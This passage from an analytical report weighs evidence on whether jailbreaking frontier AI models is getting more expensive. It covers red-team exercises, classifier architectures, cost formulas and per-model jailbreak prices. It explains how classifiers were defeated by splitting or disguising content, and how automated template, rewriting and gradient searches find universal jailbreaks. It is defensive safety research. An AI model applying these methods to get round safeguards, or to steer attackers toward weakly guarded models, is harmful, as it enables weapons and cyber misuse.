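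These times don't measure the same thing, so they don't establish a trend. Biology is among the most heavily defended domains, while safeguards against hacking have to let more requests through. The standard of success also changes from row to row. The Decoder reported that OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after the six-hour jailbreak and that UK AISI could not verify how effective the final version was. For Fable 5, SC Media quoted the institute's warning that its times do not measure relative robustness, because it had a short testing window and had to adapt its methods to long tasks.

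There are also few testers, and they keep getting better. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies called hours "a pretty rough metric" and said that whenever defenders made progress, the institute's own attackers came up with more sophisticated methods. A model that takes six hours to break in 2026 may therefore be better defended than one that took seven hours in 2025. A tester whose accounts are exempt from bans will also work faster than a criminal whose accounts can be banned.

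The remaining evidence is one fairly clean comparison (the pair of biology tests) and some later results that are consistent with further progress but don't establish it. The security vendor 0DIN counted 130 working jailbreaks against Claude Opus 4.7, 91 against Opus 4.8 and 11 against Fable 5. The last figure is a minimum, because the June suspension cut the testing short. 0DIN recommends testing models against catalogues of known attacks, and a falling count in that kind of test mostly shows that old attacks have stopped working. That still helps defenders, because an attacker who can't reuse an old jailbreak has to pay for a new one.

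### Safety follows spending

If jailbreaks are getting harder to find, this doesn't seem to be mostly a by-product of models becoming more capable. Davies reported only a weak link between capability and robustness, with an R² of 0.097. The figure comes from a public competition that UK AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan, in which people attacked many different models. It measures capability by scores on GPQA, a test of hard science questions. More capable models did slightly better (a correlation of about 0.31), but the effect was far too small to explain a 40-fold increase in expert time.

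On a single model, Davies's team needed about five hours to find a jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. The model was equally capable in both cases, so the difference must come from the safeguards the developer had built for biology. Davies also found that developers differed widely. Some recent models took about 30 minutes to break, and others took about five hours.

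This supports the defenders' case, because a company can decide to spend more, but it also limits the case to the areas where companies have spent. The UK AI Security Institute found that even in heavily guarded domains, models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak. The institute suggests that developers can more easily guard domains with few harmless uses, since strict safeguards there block less legitimate work. A higher price for biological jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence about the price of jailbreaks for fraud.

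### How Constitutional Classifiers work

Anthropic's investment is the best documented of these. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes classifiers based on a constitution, a list of plain-language rules for what the model may and may not help with. The rules allow explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but not helping to purify restricted chemicals. A language model with no refusal training wrote examples of both allowed and forbidden requests and answers. The researchers translated and paraphrased these examples, and rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also had a model invent new attacks, then trained the classifiers on all of these examples. When a new kind of misuse appears, the developer can edit the rules and generate new examples.

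The first version had two classifiers. One read the user's request. The other read the answer while the model was writing it and, after each token (a word or part of a word), estimated

*P*(complete answer is harmful | first *k* tokens)

If the estimate crossed a threshold, the system cut the answer off. Checking this way lets users see an answer as the model writes it.

Sharma and colleagues replayed a random sample of their testers' prompts to measure what each layer contributed, and found that almost all of the protection came from the classifiers. About 16% of the prompts got a harmful answer from a model with no safety training. The rate was that low because the testers had often reworded their questions so heavily that even this model gave nothing harmful. Refusal training reduced the rate only to 14%. Adding the request classifier brought it down to 2%, and adding the answer classifier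 brought it to 0.5%.

### Two exercises in 2025 and a new version in 2026

Anthropic published the results of two exercises in February 2025. In the first, it invited testers to attack a prototype over two months. About 183 people actively tried to get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 reports the testers submitted contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

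That result needs two qualifications. The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a commercial product. The testers who came closest had mostly exploited the grading, either by rewording questions until they were nearly harmless or by getting very long answers that earned points through sheer length.

Sharma and colleagues also used the best tester's record to illustrate why partial success may not be enough. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps in a technical process, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. An attacker who can retry a step or look it up elsewhere would have a better chance.

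The second exercise was a public demonstration in the week of February 3, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case. The participants had some advantages over real attackers. An automated grader told them whether each answer was good enough, and Anthropic did not patch the classifiers during the week.

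Cunningham and colleagues later found that attackers could defeat this design by splitting up harmful content or disguising the answer, so that neither classifier detected it on its own. They replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the request. This was more robust but needed 50% more computing, and the staged design brought the computing requirement back down.

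In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads the main model's internal activations. At token *t* it computes

score = σ(*W* · *ψ*ₜ + *b*)

where *ψ*ₜ is the list of activations, *W* and *b* are weights fixed in training, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The main model has already computed *ψ*ₜ, so the probe adds almost no work. For a model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier, or roughly 21,000 times fewer. In training, they averaged the probe's output over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not set it off.

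The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier. The final decision weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. Combining them works better than using either alone because they tend to make different mistakes.

Testers attacked each version in turn. In the table below, a serious weakness is an attack that got useful answers to more than five of eight target questions, and a universal jailbreak is one that got useful answers to all eight.

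| Version | Attempts | Serious weaknesses | Universal jailbreaks | Added computing, earlier generation = 100 | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | None in the programme | 28 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 198,000 | 1 | None | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The only universal jailbreak found against the exchange classifier took 100 hours to find, while the four found against the earlier generation took an average of 27 hours each. Attackers spent 1,736 hours on the last version without finding a universal jailbreak. They found one serious weakness, which took 30 hours to find.

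These numbers are encouraging, but the counts are small. If the new version had been as weak as the earlier generation, 198,000 attempts would have found 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, and the chance of finding one or none would have been about 12%. The new version is probably stronger, but the results don't establish by how much.

### The defender's bill

If the system in the table's first row added the original 23.7% to the computing needed per query, the exchange classifier added about 36%, the two-stage version 6.6% and the final version 0.8%. The last number is consistent with Anthropic's figure of roughly 1%, so computing is no longer much of a reason to leave the safeguard out.

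Refusals are harder to reduce. Part of the drop in the refusal rate from 0.38% to 0.05% probably came from retraining and different thresholds, since the earlier design refused only 0.073% of traffic when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it. The final version also refuses slightly more traffic than the two before it.

The practical effect of a false-positive rate depends on how rare harmful requests are. Suppose a service receives ten million requests a day, one in 10,000 of them is harmful, and the classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones.

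| False-positive rate | Harmless requests blocked per day | Harmful requests caught per day | Harmless blocks per harmful one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 950 | 105 |
| 0.38% | 38,000 | 950 | 40 |
| 0.05% | 5,000 | 950 | 5 |

At a false-positive rate of 1%, over 99% of the blocked requests are harmless. Spending one minute checking each block would take about 210 people working eight-hour days, compared with about 12 at the 0.05% rate. If only one request in a million is harmful, which may be more realistic for biological weapons, the 1% classifier blocks more than 10,000 harmless requests for each harmful one.

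The burden also falls more heavily on some users than others. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals rose more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic. Tech Jacks Solutions reported Anthropic's early figure that Fable 5's classifiers intervene in fewer than 5% of sessions, and remarked that this average is of little use to someone whose ordinary work triggers the classifiers.

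Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four groups: prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk work such as developing exploits, low-risk work such as scanning public systems, and benign work such as debugging. It aims to block the first two, and also blocks a large share of the third as a deliberately wide safety margin. This margin is partly meant to limit what jailbreaks can reach. Someone who gets a request slightly past the classifier's boundary gets help only with low-risk work, and would need a much better jailbreak to get help with high-risk or prohibited work. As of June 30, 2026, Anthropic regarded every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 as minor in this sense. In biology, the margin was so wide that the model launched with almost all queries blocked.

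The fallback to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, makes such a wide margin more bearable. Suppose an answer from Fable 5 is worth $1 to a user and one from Opus 4.8 is worth 80 cents. A false positive then costs the user 20 cents instead of a dollar, so the developer can block five times as many harmless requests for the same total loss. The loss is much larger for people who need something only the stronger model can do. OpenAI has made a similar trade. According to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the hacking safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models, and users can easily retry a blocked prompt on a weaker model.

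Users don't always accept these tradeoffs. Anthropic at first hid some of Fable 5's restrictions on AI development work from the users they affected. After a backlash, it told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and would make the restrictions visible. It also warned of more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Making restrictions visible weakens security, because the notice that informs honest users also gives attackers the clear yes-or-no signal that UK AISI's automated search relied on.

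### Running the search first

Developers have begun to use automated search on a scale that few attackers could match. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100, an older chip, to look for universal jailbreaks. That is about 80 A100s running for a year. At an assumed $1.50 an hour, the search would cost about $1 million, roughly 3,000 times what UK AISI paid for queries to break Anthropic's classifiers. OpenAI continues the search after release, and when someone reports a jailbreak, it reproduces the attack, fixes the weakness and tests again.

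A simple model shows when this should work. Suppose finding a given weakness takes 100,000 GPU-hours of searching on average. A developer who searches for 700,000 hours has a 99.9% chance of finding it first, while an attacker who searches for 1,000 hours has a 1% chance. If the weakness is a hundred times rarer, the developer's chance falls to 7% and the attacker's to 0.01%. But if the AI model has 10,000 weaknesses that rare, the attacker will find one on average. As in Anderson's argument about software bugs, a bigger search budget helps the developer remove common weaknesses but still leaves it exposed if rare ones are numerous.

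A developer can defend a model better by training it to resist whole families of attack instead of patching attacks one at a time. GPT-6 Astra offers some evidence that this is possible. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of jailbreaks for hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests measured only the models' own refusals, without the classifiers.

Comparisons like this can make a new model look more robust than it is. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that attacking models wrote its fixed set of test prompts to break earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do badly on it. A model may also learn to resist only the attackers it trained against. To check for this, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacking model that it had kept out of Astra's training. It also ran longer tests in which unfamiliar attackers adapted to Astra's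 replies, and counted Astra as safe against *n* attempts only if it withstood all *n*. Astra beat its predecessors on these longer tests too. OpenAI built and ran all of these tests itself, and they measure refusal rates, which don't convert directly into expert hours or dollars.

### What a new method can do

The expert hours and the automated searches cover only the attacks that people and programs tried. Someone with a different kind of attack may need far less time, and testing with old methods can't rule this out.

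Even for familiar methods, a clean test record is limited evidence of security. If an event has not occurred in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/*n*, by a standard rule of thumb. Finding no universal jailbreaks in 1,736 hours is thus compatible with a true rate of about one every 580 hours. At $100 an hour, that much labour would cost $58,000, a serious obstacle for a petty criminal but affordable for a well-funded group. The limit also applies only to attackers who resemble the testers.

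Anthropic's own tests show that a defence nobody has yet broken can soon fail. In the public demonstration, nobody had passed after five days, but four people had by the end of the seventh. The two-stage version survived 569,000 attempts in its bounty programme, but according to Cunningham and colleagues, experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The clearest example is UK AISI's search, which broke a system from the same family with $330 of queries.

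The defenders' best reply is that new methods take a lot of work to develop, as the months spent on UK AISI's attack suggest. If each new method takes that much work and the developer can respond before it spreads, jailbreaking is still getting harder for most attackers, even though a few will always get through. Davies, who has watched this from the attacking side, accepts that developers have made real progress but thinks they are a long way from stopping dedicated adversaries.

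Defences may be worth their cost even if they eventually fail. The UK AI Security Institute describes an "adaptation buffer", the period between when defenders learn of a dangerous capability and when malicious people can easily use it. Safeguards on the most capable models lengthen that period, which gives others more time to patch software or prepare for outbreaks of disease. The buffer ends when someone offers a model with the same capability and weaker safeguards, and it ends sooner as such models become cheaper to build.

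## The case that the weakest available model sets the price

Another developer may already offer a capable model with weaker safeguards. An attacker who fails to jailbreak Claude can try the same request on Gemini, Grok or a downloaded model on a rented server, and needs only one attempt to succeed. On the third view, the price that matters is therefore the lowest cost of jailbreaking any model that is good enough for the task.

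Write *C* for the cost of jailbreaking a model, *H* for the quality of the help it then gives, and *h* for the quality the task requires. The attacker's price is

the lowest *C* among all models with *H* ≥ *h*

Here are three invented models, with quality on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Model | Quality of help once jailbroken | Cost of a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | $15,000 |
| B | 80 | $300 |
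| C | 70 | $10 |

A task that needs a quality of 65 costs the attacker $10, one that needs 75 costs $300, and one that needs 85 costs $15,000. If A's developer doubles the cost of breaking A, only the third attacker pays more, whereas making B as expensive to break as A raises the second attacker's cost fiftyfold. An extra dollar of safeguards therefore does more good at B than at A, but A's developer doesn't control B's developer's spending.

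FAR.AI makes this argument in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which describes an attack as ending when the attacker gives up, the attacker draws enough attention to get caught, or one of the models complies, whichever happens first. Switching between models probably also makes the attacker harder to detect, since each developer normally sees only the attempts on its own model.

### One set of attacks on four models

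FAR.AI's July 2026 test gives the best measure of how far apart the models are. *AI Security Leaderboard* collected 67 techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums, and built software that could combine them in more than 100 million ways. It tested 1,000 combinations chosen at random and 500 that one experienced tester had put together.

The researchers had 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and hacking. Trying all 1,500 combinations on every request and all four models would have taken 2.16 million attempts, so they screened the candidates in three stages, separately for each model and domain.

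| Stage | Requests per domain | Successes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 12 |
| 3 | All 72 | 54 (75%) |

The first stage is cheap and rejects few jailbreaks that usually work. A jailbreak that works three times in four has a 97% chance of passing, while one that works one time in ten has a 0.5% chance.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 expert-built candidates | Average cost of each, random search |
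|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

A jailbreak counts here if it is universal in at least one domain. Expertise raised the share of candidates that worked on the two weaker models, from 6% to 77% on Grok and from 2% to 46% on Gemini, though the dollar figures don't include the expert's time. But the expert mostly exploited the same weaknesses that random search had found, and neither approach succeeded on the two stronger models.

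The gap also seems to persist across versions. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, the predecessors of the two stronger models. In biology, the expert's universal jailbreaks fell from ten on Grok 4.3 to none on Grok 4.5, but the number stayed the same or rose in the other four domains.

### How FAR.AI turns attempts into dollars

The $58 and $278 are simple averages: what FAR.AI spent on random search against a model, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. Multiplying back gives total spending of about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. An attacker usually needs one jailbreak in one domain, though, so FAR.AI also estimated what that would cost. Its formula comes to

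cost = *c* × [8 + *s* × (103 − 8)] × (*N* / *W*) × *D*

where

- *c* is the average price of an attempt;
- *s* is the average chance that a candidate passes a quick screen of 8 requests;
- *N* is the number of candidates, and *W* is how many of them should pass both the screen and a full check;
- *D* is a correction for near-duplicates.

The bracket gives the attempts spent on each candidate. Every candidate gets 8, and those that pass the screen get 95 more. FAR.AI chose a total of 103 because that many attempts is usually enough to distinguish a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that only just reaches 75%. *N*/*W* is the average number of candidates an attacker tests to find one that works.

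Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents, a tenth of candidates pass the screen, one candidate in 50 works, and *D* is 2. Each candidate then averages 17.5 attempts and costs about 88 cents. Fifty candidates cost $44, and the correction doubles that to $88. An attacker who skipped the screen and gave every candidate all 103 attempts would pay $515. In FAR.AI's estimates, skipping the screen makes a jailbreak roughly five to eleven times as expensive.

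The correction *D* depends on how many techniques the successful candidates share. If *m* candidates are equally likely to work and any two of them have a fraction *r* of their techniques in common, it simplifies to

*D* = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

*D* is 1 for ten jailbreaks with nothing in common, 2.8 for ten that share a fifth of their techniques, and 10 for ten copies of one jailbreak. It is a debatable estimate of an attacker's costs, because someone drawing candidates at random from the same pool would find ten copies as quickly as ten different jailbreaks. It works better as a measure of how exposed a model is, since one patch could stop all ten copies.

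The estimates by domain are:

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

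Grok's figures here are higher than $58 because each is for one jailbreak in a chosen domain, with the full check and the correction for duplicates. The $58 average counts a success in any domain. The two methods also give different results for Grok's weakest domain. Hacking is the cheapest by simple average, at $24, but in the table it is the most expensive of the four domains where random search found a universal jailbreak. Many of the hacking jailbreaks may have been very similar to one another, or only just good enough. The launch announcement describes $58 as enough for an attack that worked in every domain, but the technical report does not support this, since it lists no universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 for biology.

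The $14,200 figure is a statistical floor. Where FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak, *W* is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. The researchers set *W* to 3 instead, because if a pool should contain three working jailbreaks on average, there is only a 5% chance of finding none. The floor depends on the size of the test, so testing ten times as many candidates without a success would have raised it to about $142,000 with no change to the model. It is also identical for all four models, so it can't be used to rank Fable 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol, or Grok's biology safeguards against Claude's.

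FAR.AI describes the cost spread between models as more than a hundredfold. That holds for Grok's $58 but not for Gemini's $278, and both comparisons are between a simple average and a floor that came from a different method. In the table, the floor is 24 to 139 times the measured costs.

All of these figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, and FAR.AI warns that they are not market prices. The toolkit leaves out searches that adapt to the target's replies, such as the one UK AISI used to beat earlier safeguards from the same two companies for a few hundred dollars in queries. So $14,200 can't be used to estimate what a better method would cost.

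### Biology, and the models released since

Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models, so the weakest-model argument has less support in the domain that worries people most, at least among these hosted models. When technical requests were worded plainly, with no jailbreak, Gemini's outer safeguards blocked 97% of those about biological weapons before the model could answer, but none of those about nuclear material, explosives or hacking.

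Gleave gave two reasons on The Cognitive Revolution. Developers started with biology, partly because their voluntary commitments focused on it, and safeguards take about a year of refinement before they are ready for use. Drawing a line is also easier in biology than in chemistry. International conventions already list the chemical weapons agents, so the sensitive part is manufacturing, which has many legitimate uses.

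Grading may account for some of the gap. Human reviewers found that the automated grader FAR.AI used had missed 24% of real successes overall and 33% in biology. If it missed a third of the successes for every biology jailbreak, one that worked every time would score 67% and fall short of the 75% bar. Ten jailbreaks did pass for biology on Grok 4.3, so the misses can't have been spread that evenly, but a few others may have worked without being counted.

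The result is less comforting when a jailbreak has to achieve less to count as a success. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reported that researchers at the networking company Cisco got information about biological weapons from major chatbots within five exchanges, with success rates of up to 88%. Some information from one conversation is much less useful than a reusable jailbreak that gets detailed answers to most questions, so both results can be true.

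All four developers have released newer models since July. The security company Gray Swan has tested some of them by a different method, which measures the chance that a single attempt gets past the safeguards. In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reported that chance as 2.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon in biological misuse, and 1.4% and 5.7% in chemical misuse. The models still differ, but even Astra's safeguards fail about once in 34 attempts in biology. In Gray Swan's public contest in November 2026, which covered 24 models, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% against the model that was hardest to break to 11.4% against the easiest.

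The weakest developer in July need not stay the weakest. The security vendor F5 Labs reported in *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (2026) that Grok 4.5 entered its August ranking at the bottom. A later edition of F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* puts Grok 4.7 High third, with 93.31 points to the leader's 98. Vendors use their own methods for these rankings, but if this one is roughly right, a developer can move from the bottom to near the top within a few months. That fits FAR.AI's view that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack that already has a defence.

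FAR.AI proposes a minimum standard for safeguards, built from defences that leading developers already use. Governments could require any model they buy to meet it. Some developers may not adopt the standard on their own. Gleave said that one developer treats a serious universal jailbreak as a top-priority emergency, while another replies that fixing it is not on its roadmap. The standard would also have to cover nearly every capable model. If nine out of ten developers meet it, attackers can use the tenth developer's model, which public rankings will help them find.

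### How much help a weaker model gives

An attacker who switches to a model that is easier to jailbreak may get worse answers, because that model may be less capable and the jailbreak may also degrade its output.

Whether an attacker loses capability by switching to a less secure model depends on the task. When Fable 5 entered the F5 Labs leaderboard in August, it ranked first for both capability and security, so an attacker who gave up on it had to settle for a less capable model. But few crimes need the most capable model, and Fable 5's safeguards don't raise the price of any task a second-tier model can do.

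Kristina Nikolić, Florian Tramèr and colleagues at ETH Zurich named the second loss the jailbreak tax in a 2025 paper. In one experiment, they jailbroke a model trained to refuse mathematics questions, and its accuracy fell by as much as 92%. A loss that large would make many jailbreaks worthless. Cunningham and colleagues had also seen large losses on Claude Opus 4.

In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) revisited the question for Anthropic. They ran 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers attacking real safeguards, on Claude models of different strengths and measured accuracy on five multiple-choice science tests, mainly in biology. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score, while Claude Opus 4.6, with its reasoning set to maximum, lost 7.7%. Many of the jailbreaks disguise the request,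 and weaker models often failed because they couldn't decipher it.

These results weaken the objection, but they also show why the strongest models remain worth attacking. On all five tests, a jailbroken Opus 4.6 outperformed an unjailbroken Claude Sonnet 4.5. An attacker with a demanding task may therefore be better off paying to jailbreak the best model than using a weaker one that needs no jailbreak.

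The tax also depends on the jailbreak. Zhu and colleagues found that jailbreaks which added more text to a request tended to reduce the model's accuracy more. Strong safeguards push attackers towards elaborate jailbreaks, so these safeguards can make the model's help worse even when they fail to block it. On a weakly guarded model a simple jailbreak may be enough, and the attacker probably spends less on the search and loses less accuracy. But defenders can't rely on this effect. UK AISI's automated attack got past Anthropic's classifiers on 92% to 100% of test questions and lowered Opus 4.6's score by only 2%.

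Jailbroken models still lose some performance, a loss known as the jailbreak tax. Averaged over all the models, the loss was 21.8% on the test that needed the most reasoning and 12% on the one that needed the least. In a preliminary experiment on a multi-step task, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40%. The researchers also tried ten ways of asking for each jailbreak and kept the best score, which they could identify because they knew the right answers. A novice usually doesn't know them, so would lose more than these figures show. Still, Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on the tax when they argue that a model is safe.

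FAR.AI checked that the answers it got from Grok and Gemini were detailed, stayed on topic and covered at least half of the harmful points on a list, but it did not check whether they were correct. The $58 therefore bought answers that looked useful, some of which may have been wrong.

### Models that nobody can patch

The argument is hardest to answer for open-weight models, which anyone can download. An attacker with a private copy needs no accounts and pays for hardware instead of queries. The developer can't rate-limit or patch that copy and is unlikely to notice the attack.

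The fixed cost of breaking an open-weight model is also low. Gleave said that FAR.AI tests every leading open-weight release and has never needed more than a few hours to break one, while a determined expert needs weeks to break OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. At $100 an hour, three hours of work costs about $300 and two working weeks cost about $8,000. Davies put the difference at about 15 times. FAR.AI left open-weight models out of the first edition of its leaderboard while it worked out a fair standard for them.

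Two separate tests show how little skill it can take to jailbreak these models. In May 2026, FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* found that low-skill attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time against DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. A public jailbreak for its predecessor still worked unchanged. In November, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reported that a newer model from the Chinese company Moonshot helped with 0.3% of harmful requests when asked directly, and with up to 99.4% when the same short text was added to each request. Nobody needs an automated search to find a jailbreak that simple, so the falling price of queries doesn't make the attack any easier.

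People with legitimate reasons already switch models as this argument predicts. FAR.AI used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro to produce most of the hundreds of harmful requests for its leaderboard and the sample answers to grade against. It had open-weight models rate the technical requests because closed models often refused. According to Gleave, OpenAI had to use an open-weight model to investigate a break-in at Hugging Face by one of its own AI agents, because closed models would not help with the analysis.

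How much this matters for the most dangerous tasks depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* described an attempt to make the company's open-weight model, gpt-oss, as dangerous as possible. Even after retraining for biology and hacking, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "High" capability level for biological risk. That was reassuring about gpt-oss, but open-weight models have improved a great deal since. F5 Labs wrote in August 2026 that these models were closing the capability gap while the security gap stayed the same.

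If that continues, safeguards on a hosted model raise the price of a given kind of help only until an open-weight model can provide it. Gleave expects that if every American developer adopted the best safeguards, the remaining misuse would move to open-weight models, most of which come from China. A minimum standard for hosted models would still be useful in the meantime, because running a large model privately takes technical skill and either expensive hardware or a rented server.

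### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A developer can also try to make a jailbroken model less useful to attackers by removing dangerous material from its training data. No number of queries can extract knowledge the model never acquired, so this safeguard lowers *V*, the value of the jailbreak, while every other safeguard raises the attacker's costs. It also still applies after someone downloads the weights.

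This method probably works poorly for hacking. Gleave pointed out that writing malware is not very different from writing ordinary system software, so a model that learns to program well will pick up much of the skill anyway. Dangerous biology may depend more on specific facts that a developer can find and remove. Gleave is optimistic about the method and noted that several research groups, including UK AISI, have found that it works. OpenAI used it for gpt-oss.

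Gleave says filtering training data isn't standard because nobody wants to interfere with the most expensive stage of building a model. A developer can adjust a classifier in an afternoon, but it may not find out that a filter removed too much until the training run is over. Smaller experiments are affordable. Gleave estimated that FAR.AI could train near-copies of a small Nvidia model for about $100,000 each and of a much larger one for about $2 million.

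An attacker can try to put the missing knowledge back, either by giving the model access to the web or by training it further on the removed material. OpenAI did both in its biology experiment with gpt-oss. Further training takes data, computing and skill that most novices lack. But it only has to be done once, because whoever does it can publish the retrained weights for everyone else to download.

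## Is the total cost of an attack falling?

The three positions differ on whether the total cost of an attack is falling, whether monitoring can raise it again, whether developers can patch jailbreaks before attackers get much use out of them, and what market prices indicate about how hard jailbreaks are to find. This report takes up total cost first because the attackers' case depends on it most.

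Some of the disagreement about total cost comes from counting different things, such as the price of queries or the hours that experts need.

### Four units of cost

Besides queries, dollars and expert hours, researchers sometimes count floating-point operations (FLOPs), the additions and multiplications that a chip performs. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) argue for using FLOPs as a common measure of an attacker's effort, like the work factor in older computer security. The number of FLOPs doesn't depend on the chip or on prices, so researchers can use it to compare attacks that work in very different ways.

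| Unit | A known figure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 660,000 in UK AISI's search against Anthropic's classifiers | The length and price of each query, and the work of designing the search |
| Dollars | $330 for those queries | Labour, replacement accounts and the risk of getting caught |
| Expert hours | Over 7 hours for a universal biology jailbreak in UK AISI's tests | Computing costs, and how few people have the skill |
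| FLOPs | About 400 trillion per request for one attack to reach a 50% success rate on a small open model, according to Ehghaghi and colleagues | Labour, and what the attacker pays for each operation |

The number of queries an attack takes and its cost in dollars can move in opposite directions. UK AISI's search against a newer version of Anthropic's classifiers used about twice as many queries as there were chats in the company's public demonstration nine months earlier. But the search cost about 87% less, assuming that labour costs $100 an hour and that the search took one person three months, compared with the 3,700 hours participants spent on the demonstration.

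An attack's dollar cost can also change independently of the FLOPs it uses. An attacker using a hosted model pays the developer's price for each token, regardless of how much computation the token requires, so a price cut makes an attack cheaper even if it uses as many FLOPs as before.

The resource that matters most is the one an attacker runs short of. A fraudster with a stolen payment card may not care about the price of queries but may not know anyone who can build a search tool. A group with one skilled member has to ration that person's hours. An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed has to limit the number of queries.

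### How much computation an attack takes

Most jailbreak tests allow a fixed number of queries and report how often the attack succeeds, but not how many queries each success took. Ehghaghi and colleagues give the example of two models asked to write a defamatory article. One complies immediately, and the other complies only on the tenth attempt. If the test allows ten queries, both models get the same score, even though the second took ten times the effort.

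The researchers instead use a risk-compute curve. They run an attack on a large set of harmful requests, stopping on each one when the attack succeeds or after ten queries. For each number of queries allowed, they plot the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded, which they call the risk, against the average computation used per request. The compute to 50% risk is the average computation per request at which the risk first reaches 50%.

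Suppose an attack is run on 100 requests, and each attempt at a request uses 4 units of compute. The first attempt succeeds on 30 requests, so the risk is 30% at an average of 4 units per request. The other 70 requests need a second attempt, which succeeds on 20 of them. The risk is now 50% and the average is 4 + 0.7 × 4 = 6.8 units, so the compute to 50% risk is 6.8 units.

To count the computation, Ehghaghi and colleagues use a standard approximation for running a model:

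FLOPs ≈ 2 × *N* × *L*

where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *L* is the number of tokens it processes. A model with 8 billion parameters uses about 4 trillion FLOPs, or 4 teraFLOPs, to write 250 tokens.

They tested three types of attack, which differ greatly in the cost of each step:

- A template attack puts the request into a ready-made prompt. Each step costs one answer from the target and one check by a judge, a separate model that decides whether the answer is harmful.
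- A rewriting attack also uses an attacking model, which rewords the request after each refusal.
- A gradient attack uses the target's own weights to search for text that will make it comply. Each step costs the equivalent of about 131 short passes through the target, plus the answer and the check.

On a model with 7 billion parameters, those 131 passes take roughly 180 teraFLOPs, compared with about 3.5 for a single answer. A test that counts queries would count both kinds of step equally.

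The table below gives the compute to 50% risk in teraFLOPs per request. Qwen2.5 is a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Tulu 3 is an open model with public copies from several stages of its training.

| Model | Gradient attack | Rewriting attack | Template attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 16 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 174 | 34 | 13 |
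| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 400 | 39 | 23 |
| Tulu 3 (8 billion), before safety training | 59 | 11 | 9 |
| After training on example answers | Not reached | Not reached | 52 |
| After training on preferences between answers | 521 | 80 | 41 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 504 | 72 | 26 |

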